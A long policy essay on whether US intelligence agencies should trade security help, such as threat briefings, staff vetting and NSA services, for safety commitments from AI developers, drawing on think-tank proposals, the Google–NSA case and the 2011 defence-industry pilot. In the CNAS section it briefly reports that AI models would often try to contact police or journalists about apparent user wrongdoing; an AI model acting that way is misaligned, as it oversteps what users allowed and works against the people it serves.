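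Only a small core of people would see the most sensitive material. Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens, and thinks it is unrealistic to share secrets widely inside companies that employ many foreigners. Other experts could get one-off briefings when needed. The government and the companies could share the cost and lend each other staff.

Her proposed protections are meant to make it safe for companies to report. Officials could not use shared threat data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement. The centre would be separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing. Companies would supply information about suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. They would also help govern the centre, which might reassure them that information would flow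 both ways.

This is a good answer to the fear that help is a way to gain control, but it provides only part of the protection a developer needs against spies. Hersman would start with biological threats, and most of the centre's work would concern people misusing models. Warning a developer about a plot to steal model weights would fit the centre's remit, but vetting a new engineer or guarding a data centre would need other arrangements.

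Hersman's centre also involves bargaining. She suggests attracting companies with relief from legal liability and from some export-control risks, because sending the government certain weapons-related findings can itself expose a company to prosecution. She also says that the centre requires reciprocity. The firewall would stop officials from using a company's report against it, but would not by itself guarantee a place to a company that reported nothing. The centre could end up limited to companies that share information, even though its purpose is to bring more companies in.

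### The proposals from IAPS, CSET and CNAS

Hersman cites three think-tank proposals as signs of growing agreement on better channels between government and AI companies. The proposals all support sharing more information, but they cover much less about what should happen to a developer that will not cooperate.

The most recent proposal is *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They want the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships, for voluntary help in detecting threats, to leading AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would compile intelligence on AI risks and share it with companies at suitable classification levels. Because the NSA would choose its partners by what they hold, its part of the plan is closer to protecting every leading developer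 than to rewarding cooperation.

Rosen and Covino also want companies to let the government test models that they use only internally, and to devote some of their computing power to safety research. A government might seek such commitments in exchange for help, but the memo does not make them a condition of NSA support. IAPS later wrote that the June executive order had advanced several of the memo's recommendations through a voluntary process, but had left important questions about implementation open.

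CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a July 2025 post from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also fits better with wide protection. It argues that agencies should share intelligence and their experience of running secure facilities because American models are vulnerable to theft by China. It doesn't make this help conditional on commitments from developers. It argues just as firmly that developers should disclose how they manage risks, with legislation as the fallback if they don't do so voluntarily.

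The CSET post suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association that had six leading developers as members at the time, could act as a contact point for security agencies. This would save its members effort, but a developer outside the association would need another way to reach the agencies and could be left out even though nobody had decided to punish it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is harder to place. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) is mainly about getting information from developers to the government. It warns that companies may share less as openness becomes more harmful to them. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that one of its models would often try to contact police or journalists about apparent wrongdoing by users, although later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to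 work with the government to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation.

CNAS wants the government to have a plan ready to make both information sharing and dangerous-capability tests compulsory if voluntary sharing fails. It also suggests that protection from liability could encourage companies to share. In its summary, the report recommends industry representation in a proposed centre for exchanging information about AI threats, but it does not present this as a reward. If a developer refused to cooperate, CNAS would turn to legal compulsion before withholding warnings.

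Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, would make security compulsory for the most dangerous models. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes government-audited data centres, state secrecy for models and training methods, and federal vetting and clearances for staff, while leaving low-risk models unregulated. Arnold presents the spending as a joint investment by government and companies, which might make it more acceptable to them. If Congress passed such a law, the government would no longer have to offer those developers briefings in return for security commitments, and could instead help them because they needed it to comply.

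### The factual questions behind the disagreement

The choice between these views depends largely on how valuable the help is to a developer that already employs former intelligence officers and has a large security budget. If such a company would learn little from a classified briefing, it will not accept an outside evaluation to get one, and withholding the briefing would do little harm. If the agency regularly knows about attacks that the company cannot detect, the offer is far more attractive, but going without the help is also far more dangerous. An exchange works best where the help is valuable enough to change a company's behaviour but its absence would not leave the country badly exposed. Vetting and attack exercises may meet those conditions better than urgent warnings.

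The two views also make different assumptions about who can receive help and who can be denied it. Clearance rules may prevent a developer that is willing to cooperate from receiving the reward because it has foreign investors or staff. A developer that refused every commitment may still learn from public warnings much of what members learned in private.

If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may be unable to carry out a threat to refuse help, and the developer may withhold its own reports of attacks and misuse. A developer that does accept commitments needs to know whether the agency can lawfully impose them and whether a later administration will keep the government's side of the bargain.

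## Why developers may keep intelligence agencies at a distance

A developer may want protection from foreign spies but not a close relationship with the agencies that offer it. It may fear that the relationship would frighten off foreign customers, expose it to regulators or slowly give the state control of its work.

At least one leading developer has publicly asked for closer contact with intelligence agencies. In its March 2025 submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for classified channels between developers and the agencies, and for faster clearances for people in the industry. Its founders later told investors that it already worked with governments in areas including "intelligence collection", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Outsiders have inferred many of the motives for keeping a distance,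 and the best-documented case involves Google, years before the AI boom.

### Google and the NSA in 2010

On 12 January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network. Industry experts said the hackers had targeted Google's source code and more than 30 other companies (Nakashima, 2010, *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*). AI developers today fear similar theft.

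Google approached the NSA shortly afterwards, according to Nakashima's unnamed sources. The agency would help it understand how the hackers got in, judge how skilled they were, and look for weaknesses in its hardware and software. Google might describe the malicious code it had found. But the NSA would not see users' searches or emails, and Google would not share proprietary data about what the thieves had taken, a disclosure that would have worried shareholders.

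The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the NSA's general counsel drafted an agreement within 24 hours of Google's announcement, according to a case history kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. The draft would have let the agency examine some of the data on the intrusion. The talks were still going on weeks later. Google and the NSA declined to comment on the partnership, so accounts of the limits and the reasons for them come from anonymous sources, and the public does not know what the two finally agreed.

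Civil liberties groups objected at once. In *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!*, German (2010) wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union that the NSA "is mainly a spy agency, not a cybersecurity agency".

### EPIC v. NSA

EPIC used the Freedom of Information Act to request the NSA's records of any agreement with Google and of their communications about Gmail. The NSA gave a Glomar response, meaning it would neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records. EPIC sued and lost, and a federal appeals court upheld the NSA's refusal on 11 May 2012.

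The court relied on a 1959 law under which the NSA does not have to disclose its functions or activities. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Brown (2012) reasoned for the court that even confirming or denying that the records existed could reveal whether the agency had investigated the attack and thought it a threat to government systems. Any relationship with a private company counted as an NSA activity, whichever side had started it. Newspaper reports could not waive the protection; only an official acknowledgement by the agency could. The NSA did not have to search for the records.

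Brown added that companies "might hesitate or decline to contact the agency" if that contact could become public. This was a judge's view of how companies behave, and Google was not a party to the case.

The ruling should reassure a developer that wants to ask the NSA for help quietly. It offers less reassurance about dealings with the Energy Department or the FBI, because the 1959 law covers only the NSA. It also leaves foreign customers uncertain. A German bank that suspects a developer of sharing its data with the NSA can ask the developer, but it cannot check the answer against the agency's records.

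### Foreign customers and the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies that were legally required to supply them.

Two months later, *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (2013), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. The estimate drew partly on a survey in which 10% of foreign respondents had cancelled a project with an American provider. Cisco, which makes network equipment, expected to lose roughly 10% of its quarterly revenue, and a web-hosting company reportedly lost more than half its overseas clients, according to Business Insider's *New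 Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*.

The research firm Forrester later asked 1,668 business technology buyers outside the United States what they had done. According to SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015), about 9% had "halted or reduced" their spending with American cloud providers over NSA spying. Despite the headline, some may only have cut back. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* puts the lost revenue at $47 billion over three years, which Forrester calls far less than the first forecasts. This total is higher than the think tank's figure only because it includes outsourcing. Forrester attributes just over $500 million of it to cloud services, about a fortieth of the think tank's lower estimate.

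In June 2015 the think tank said that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion but gave no new total (Fortune, 2015). Forrester's figures are the better guide because they are based on what buyers said they had done, while the think tank's began as a forecast. Forrester's figures suggest that most foreign customers would stay with a developer known to work with an intelligence agency, though the few who left could still cost it a lot of money.

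PRISM also involved customers' messages, whereas an agency can brief a developer on foreign hackers or check a job applicant without seeing any customer data. The developer can promise customers in their contracts that the agency will never see their data, but they would have to take the developer's word for it. If a developer sells little to governments, that revenue would also do little to offset lost foreign sales. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

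A dispute with the government can also drive customers away. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Reports that lead to prosecution

A developer that asks for help usually has to reveal what went wrong. Suppose it reports that a spy has copied some of its source code, and the agency asks who could open the files. The access list shows that several foreign engineers had been reading export-controlled code without the licence they needed, so the developer is now suspected of breaking export rules.

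Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that its export compliance has not always been effective and that it has voluntarily disclosed breaches, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also warns that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither account reports Anthropic saying that officials would misuse information it shared for security reasons, though it is fairly natural to infer that a company expecting unfair treatment would worry about this.

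To address this fear, Hersman proposes a firewall between shared threat data and punishment. She cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent for legal protection. She also considers competition law, since rivals that pool information can appear to be colluding. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that well-designed sharing need not cause a problem. The centre could also combine anonymised data itself, so that companies never saw one another's data.

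A firewall written into law would protect a developer better than an official's promise, but it would not stop prosecutors who learned of the unlicensed access from someone else, such as a former employee.

### Agencies that also break into networks

The NSA defends some networks and breaks into others, and the two jobs can conflict. For example, it might be exploiting an unpatched flaw in data-centre software to read a foreign ministry's files. If it warns an AI developer, the software's maker may hear of the flaw and fix it, and the agency will lose access to the files. If it keeps quiet, another country's hackers may find the same flaw and use it against the developer.

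US agencies are known to stockpile such flaws for later use, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. But the agencies also have a reason to disclose them. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that if Americans exploit a flaw in an enemy's network, they must be able to defend against it at home. That reason becomes stronger the more officials value AI developers. A tear line may also let the agency protect the company without revealing the flaw.

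In October 2013, the *Washington Post* reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had been secretly tapping the links between Google's data centres abroad. Google had reportedly turned to the NSA for protection less than four years earlier.

AI developers have an extra worry because their models can now find security flaws. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones. An agency that wants access to every developer's models, as the NSA does, might prefer that some of those flaws stay unfixed. Anthropic still told the government about the model early, which a company official described to Defense One as "a priority from the start". The official named CISA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, neither of which spies abroad. A developer can reduce the conflict by dealing mainly with civilian bodies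 like these, but these bodies have less secret intelligence of their own to share.

### Secrets a company cannot use

A head of security with a clearance cannot explain a classified warning to the company's board or its engineers. If she learns from the warning that a supplier works for a foreign intelligence service, she can advise against renewing its contract but cannot say why, and the directors may keep the supplier because it is cheaper. She would have been freer to speak if a private investigator had told her the same thing.

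Listed companies also have duties to investors. US securities rules require them to disclose a serious cyber attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general, but not the company, can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

Tear lines would help, and Hersman also wants a timetable for lowering the classification of each report. Both would help less with a suspect supplier or employee than with a technical threat, because the supplier's or employee's name may be the information that has to stay secret.

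### Colleagues without clearances

In a company with many foreign researchers, a classified briefing would exclude some of the staff. The person who invented a training method might not be allowed into the meeting about who is trying to steal it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a CSET figure that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share unable to get a clearance would be smaller, since many immigrants become citizens and some Americans study abroad.

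In June 2026, an export order forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so the company suddenly had to shut out its own foreign employees for more than two weeks. The order had nothing to do with security help, but employees who lived through it may not welcome another arrangement that treats them differently by nationality.

Giving security clearances to only a small group of staff, as in Hersman's plan, would limit the division between cleared and uncleared employees if the group turned its briefings into ordinary instructions that everyone else could follow.

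### What the law lets an employer check

Companies in the United States have much less freedom to investigate people than intelligence agencies do. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie detector test. A narrow exception covers current employees whom the company reasonably suspects of causing a specific loss. The Act also lets the government test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors for counterintelligence purposes. A developer that works with an agency without a contract might fall outside that exemption.

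Discrimination law also limits what a developer can do about spies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating based on national origin. Immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. A developer therefore cannot reject everyone born in China because it is worried about Chinese spies, though it can reject an applicant who cannot get a security clearance that the job legally requires.

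In California, where most leading developers have their headquarters, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must also tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that the rule can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

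The Just Security article suggests that the vetting help in NSPM-11 could get round this, because the government would keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override the California procedures for a small number of sensitive jobs.

This would solve the developer's paperwork problem but could expose it to discrimination lawsuits. Title VII has an exception for jobs with national security requirements set by a statute or executive order, but a voluntary recommendation may not count as a requirement. If a rejected engineer sued, the developer might have to defend its decision without having seen the reasons for it. The engineer would be even worse off, with no way to correct a mistake such as being confused with someone who has a similar name.

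### Vetting foreign staff without excluding them

According to a report in *The Information* cited by Just Security, some US officials considered going beyond vetting by barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The case for a ban is that a foreign government can pressure even a loyal researcher whose parents still live under its rule. A ban is also simpler to apply than vetting, which depends on examiners noticing the right things.

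The Just Security article argues that a ban would drive the best researchers to foreign competitors, including those in China, which actively recruits them. It proposes adapting a system that arms makers and chip companies have used for decades. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Companies therefore write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how they screen people and protect the information.

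Under the proposal, the checks would depend on how much damage a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, would face questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties.
- The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would get the most rigorous checks, based on the government's own clearance guidelines, and these would continue after hiring.

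Developers would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

The middle group is hard to assess without considering nationality. One test in the existing arms-export rules is continuing contact with nationals of certain countries, and almost every Chinese researcher who calls family in China has such contact. The result would depend on whether the examiner treated those calls as normal or suspicious. Some exclusions would remain in any case, because Chinese nationals may need individual export licences for some work, and the government's policy is to refuse them licences for military technology. According to the article, developers will probably keep them out of certain weapons-related tests, but not away from models in general.

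A total ban would prevent some thefts, but it would also remove many people who were never a risk and do nothing about citizens who take bribes. Graduated vetting fits the threat better. Because it requires government records, it is one of the strongest reasons for a developer to accept an agency's help.

### Employee objections

AI workers have objected to government work before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Staff may object less to a security partnership with the NSA, because it would protect their own work from theft, whereas Maven put Google's technology to military use.

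Vetting seems more likely to cause trouble. A researcher on a temporary visa may worry that her answers about relatives abroad will reach immigration officials. Anthropic's filing lists visa decisions affecting its employees among the ways its political views could hurt the company, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico. A written rule keeping vetting files out of immigration cases would help if employees believed the government would follow it.

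### From voluntary help to state control

The broadest fear is that help gradually turns into control. An agency might begin by advising on a data centre's locks, then vet the staff there, then object when the developer hires somebody against its advice. Eventually the developer might need permission to release a model.

Developers have some reason to worry about state control. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. According to Freedom Bunker, the Department of War had also suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits on military use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that NSPM-11 dropped the detailed rules on government use of AI that accompanied Biden's memorandum. A developer that grows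 close to the agencies therefore has fewer published limits to cite if they later ask more of it.

But the government did not need a security partnership to threaten Anthropic or restrict its models, and a developer that refuses help remains subject to the same laws. A partnership could, however, make a developer dependent on the agency. Once the agency has vetted a thousand employees and designed the alarm system, the developer would find it hard to manage alone, and the agency could use that to win concessions. A developer can limit this danger by accepting help for a fixed period, keeping the right to leave, and maintaining its own security team, including the kind of former intelligence officers that companies already hire.

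## What classified help adds to a developer's own defences

Large AI developers already employ former spies and can buy warnings about hackers. They will accept conditions in return for a government's help only if that help adds enough to these defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for secret intelligence, so they evidently expect to gain something from it. But when the US government shared such intelligence with defence companies in 2011, those with good security gained little.

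### What developers have asked for

Anthropic's *Request for Information (RFI) on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the company's submission for the AI Action Plan, made the most detailed request. It called for classified channels to the intelligence agencies, along with unclassified ones, to carry reports of attacks on developers and of foreigners misusing models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the centres through which banks, power companies and other critical industries exchange warnings. It also wanted regular contact with the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

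Anthropic did not offer a commitment in return. Elsewhere in its submission, it wrote that the government should require developers like itself to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. So a government that wanted those tests may not have needed to offer briefings to get Anthropic's consent. To encourage better security, the company suggested putting requirements into government contracts, which would make federal business the reward.

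OpenAI's submission, sent a week later, proposed something closer to an exchange. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, suggested a voluntary partnership run by the Commerce Department. Companies would keep officials informed about their models' risks and abilities, and agencies would set up secure government sites to test the models. The government would give companies classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage.

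However, Lehane separately listed the incentives for joining, which included an easier route to government contracts, protection for any information that companies shared, and relief from state laws on AI. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI seems to have expected contracts and legal relief to attract companies more than intelligence would, though the layout of a lobbying document is weak evidence of what companies value.

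Lehane also asked for faster facility clearances, which he said could take a year or longer. OpenAI wanted them so that developers could build custom models for national security agencies. Such a clearance might also let a developer receive classified warnings, but the request is stronger evidence of OpenAI's interest in government work than of its concern about spying.

When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's "security coordination" and noted that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. The government had adopted the general idea without attaching a commitment to it. Developers give up nothing by asking for intelligence, so neither submission shows how much they would give up to get it.

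### Former spies and commercial intelligence

Counterintelligence hiring is new at leading AI companies, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Most salaries range from $200,000 to about $500,000, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic hired 9 people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, according to Revelio figures in Amar Ujala's Hindi newspaper report *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026). Even if all 33 earned $500,000, their pay would total $16.5 million a year, a small sum for a company that, before its listing, looked likely to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

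Developers also train ordinary staff to notice spies, which doesn't require a security clearance. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a scenario that OpenAI has presented to employees, in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case a foreign intelligence service has recruited the cleaners. Constantin reports that OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices.

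OpenAI has had Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board since June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run the NSA's cyber security work. People like these no longer have access to government files, but they know how agencies make decisions and which official to call. Through these contacts, a large developer may get informal advice that a small one could get only through a formal partnership. The partnership would then be worth less to the large developer.

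A company can go further and build its own small intelligence service. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes machines for printing advanced chips, has set up an "Intelligence Fusion Centre". According to The Straits Times, it was advertising in November 2026 for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience.

Security firms sell knowledge they gain from investigating break-ins and running protective software on many customers' machines. When hackers use a new method against a bank, the firm can warn its other customers, sometimes before any government does. These firms are less useful against a method that a foreign intelligence service has built to attack one AI developer and used nowhere else, because they have no earlier victim to learn from.

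Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum says in its *FMF Response* (2025) that it draws on its members' expertise to develop best practices. Such a group is well placed to deal with distillation, because a foreign laboratory may open similar fake accounts with several developers, each of which sees only part of the pattern. It can do much less about a planned burglary or an employee newly recruited as a spy, because its members can share only what at least one of them has noticed.

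Money can't solve all of a developer's security problems. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply, which hurts companies that can't match the pay at OpenAI or Anthropic. A security team may also see a danger but be unable to remove it. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits for such jobs, said that "security teams don't have a veto" because executives do as they like. A warning from the FBI might carry more weight with a chief executive than the same advice from an employee.

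### The Pentagon's pilot of 2011

The best test of what secret data adds to a company's own defences is the Defense Industrial Base pilot, which began in May 2011. The NSA took "signatures", or patterns that identify malicious code, from its classified files and gave them to internet carriers such as AT&T and Verizon. The carriers checked the traffic of 17 defence companies against the signatures, quarantined malicious emails and redirected traffic bound for hostile websites. Because the carriers did the screening, the companies did not have to handle the secret data and the NSA did not have to monitor their networks directly.

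Early reports on the pilot were good. About halfway through its planned 90 days, William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, said it had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen", according to DVIDS (2011), the US military's media service.

Carnegie Mellon University then studied the pilot for the Pentagon. The carriers had detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two of those detections depended on NSA data that the companies didn't already have. The Pentagon did not publish the study, so these numbers come from the *Washington Post*, as relayed by ExecutiveGov. They are compatible with Lynn's statement, because a list can contain hundreds of new signatures that almost never match anything in a company's email.

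The researchers found that in the early stages the signatures were "stale when deployed", according to Benton's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, a summary of the *Post*'s report. Hackers can change their code quickly, and a signature that reaches the carrier after the change won't detect the new code. The study also found that the carriers could be trusted with NSA data and that companies with weaker defences could benefit most.

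Five of the 17 companies left during the pilot. A Pentagon spokesman said they had chosen to spend their resources on other priorities, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). Participants had to pay the carriers to scan their traffic. Four of the five were considering rejoining in a modified version, in which the government would send them the signatures directly, so they would no longer need the carriers. Most of the companies that left therefore still wanted the secret data, but apparently not at that price and in that form.

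This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to trade intelligence for safety commitments. These companies were obvious targets for foreign spies, yet nearly a third of them gave up classified protection when the main burden was money and some staff time. An outside evaluation of an unreleased model could be a much greater burden for a developer.

The pilot may understate the value of the NSA's data. Counting detections gives a common virus the same weight as an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and either of the two extra detections could have prevented a very damaging theft. The pilot was also part of a wider Pentagon programme for protecting contractors, so some of the data that the companies "already had" may have come from the government. Signatures are also only one kind of help, and the result has little bearing on the value of, for example, a warning that a particular engineer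 is meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

### Sharing with more companies

The Department of Homeland Security took over the idea and extended it to other industries as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. About 54 companies expressed interest, but few were willing to invest, because the government provided no funding, according to Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off*. An internet carrier that wanted to join could wait eight months for the department to vet it.

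The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent out about 60 indicators a week, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address. In 2014 the department's inspector general found that staff reviewed the indicators by hand and that their quality was inconsistent. Most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere, according to Infowarrior's *Who Receives Hacker Threat Info From DHS?*, a press report reposted on a mailing list. Companies therefore went through a slow security procedure to receive a good deal of material they could have found without it.

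The department's next scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, used unclassified data. Launched in 2016, it let companies and agencies exchange indicators automatically within moments. By 2020 it had more members and carried more information, but its data was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to the inspector general's review quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

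The number of participating companies and agencies then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, citing the inspector general's 2024 review, reports that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period. CISA, which runs the service, blamed part of that fall on one federal agency that had stopped contributing. If one member can make that much difference, most of the others were probably there to receive information rather than supply it.

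Officials also had reasons to hold back their best material. Some agencies refused to share widely for fear of endangering operations in progress, and many couldn't move information between classified and unclassified systems, according to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*. The service also sent everybody the same feed, though an AI developer needs only the few hostile addresses that belong to people trying to break into AI developers.

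DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that, by September 2025, CISA had not decided what to do with the service once the law behind it expired. The service's decline shows that companies will leave a free scheme if the information it provides is poor. The decline is weaker evidence about classified briefings, which officials can tailor to the few people attending.

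### The NSA's free services for military suppliers

The NSA now works more closely with individual companies. Analysts at a military supplier can get a secure channel to the agency, where they receive unpublished intelligence about threats to their industry and can ask questions about it. Hundreds of companies have enrolled, and NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* claims that the agency has exposed and stopped active attacks by foreign states on some of them. A company that can ask which of its machines to check first may get much more out of a warning than one that receives a list of signatures.

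The agency also offers automated attack tests of company networks. These tests found 50,000 weaknesses at 200 contractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*. They required network access and good software but no secret intelligence, and a rich developer can buy such tests from a security firm.

A third service blocks connections to known hostile addresses. It had blocked 4 billion attempts by November 2024, of which more than 140 million involved indicators supplied by the NSA, according to NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024). That share, about 3.5%, is close to the 4% from the 2011 pilot, but the two figures measure different things. One infected laptop can try to reach the same address thousands of times, so 140 million blocks could represent a much smaller number of attacks. The NSA's figures also do not show how many of its addresses were missing from commercial lists. In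 both cases, though, most of what the service caught did not depend on the NSA's own information.

About 1,000 contractors had signed up by the time of the Infosecurity Magazine report, out of a defence industry of more than 100,000 firms. About 80% of those firms are small businesses, which often have few IT staff and gain most from free protection. The magazine also mentions AI companies whose models the Pentagon is adopting.

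To qualify, a company needs a current Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. It doesn't have to publish safety tests or let outsiders evaluate its models. A developer that supplies the Pentagon can already get these basic services, so a new partnership would have to provide something better to win further commitments.

### Help that only a state can give

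Private security teams mostly learn from what happens on their own premises and networks, whereas a spy agency might intercept a foreign officer's order to copy one developer's weights before a certain date. If warned, the developer could disconnect the storage system or restrict access to it.

An agency can also notice a theft that the victim has missed. Many companies first learn of a break-in from somebody else, such as a government, a security firm, a supplier or hackers demanding a ransom. Governments have an advantage in detecting thefts by foreign spy services, which don't usually announce themselves, because an agency that has broken into a spy service's computers may see the stolen files there.

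Against insider threats, the state's main advantage is that it can identify foreign intelligence officers. Suppose a researcher tells her security team that a man she met at a conference keeps inviting her to dinner and asking about training methods. Former CIA officers on the team will recognise the pattern, but they probably can't tell whether he works for an intelligence service, a rival company or a recruitment agency. The FBI might have his photograph on file from an earlier posting under another name. Identifying him could prevent a theft that no software would catch, since the researcher would be sharing only what she remembered.

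Government records are also valuable for vetting, but a clean record shows only that the government had found nothing by the day of the check. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that detects insider risks, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the usual approach is to verify someone's identity and then trust them, which misses threats that develop later. A developer can partly overcome this limit by paying for its own monitoring. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer two years after she passes vetting, monitoring her file access might reveal more than a second search of government files.

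Finally, only a state can arrest a spy. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets for China. In 2022 a jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received 42 months in prison. Such cases may deter others, but a government brings them for its own reasons, and a developer usually benefits whether or not it has made commitments.

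An agency may also know nothing about a foreign plot against a developer, because it has to choose whom to monitor and the plot may involve people it has never heard of. A developer that makes commitments in return for intelligence might attend briefings for three years without hearing anything its own staff didn't know, then receive one warning that saves its most important model.

### What the help is worth to large and small developers

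A rough calculation shows how much a developer might accept for such a rare warning. Imagine that the theft of its best model would cost a company $5 billion. In any one year there is a 1% chance that an agency will give it a warning that stops such a theft and that its own team would have missed. The arrangement is then worth about $50 million a year to the company:

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

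In return for classified help, the company would readily let outsiders test its models at a cost of $5 million a year, but it would not delay a major release by three months if the delay cost $500 million. If the chance of such a warning were 10%, the expected benefit of the help would roughly equal the cost of the delay.

These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate its own. It can't judge how useful a secret is before hearing it, and afterwards it has less reason to make commitments in return. An agency could solve this by giving a developer a few good warnings unconditionally, then asking for commitments before sharing more. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else, so a developer may turn down an exchange that would be good for the country.

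Lists of hostile addresses and routine network tests are of little use to a large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can buy them or already has staff who do the work. General briefings on how foreign services operate are somewhat more useful, mainly because they help the security team decide where to look. The most useful help is specific to the company: a warning about a planned attack, the identity of a suspected agent, or a check of government records before somebody gets access to the weights. Of these, vetting is the easiest to offer in exchange for cooperation, because the developer needs it every time it fills a sensitive job and can tell whether the agency is delivering it, whereas a warning may come once in several years or never.

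A small developer would gain more than a large one from almost everything on the list. It may have no former intelligence officers, and free tests and blocked addresses could close gaps that its larger rivals closed long ago. But it might struggle to use classified material, which requires staff with security clearances and someone with time to turn a briefing into instructions. A government will also be less interested in its safety commitments if it has only a modest model.

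The developers most likely to accept conditions for ordinary security help are therefore often the ones whose commitments matter least. The exception is a small company with a very advanced model. A foreign intelligence service would want that model's weights as much as a larger rival's, but the company could not match the rival's security team. An agency that offered to vet its staff and test its network could reasonably ask for substantial commitments in return.

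## Clearances and foreign ownership: who can receive classified help

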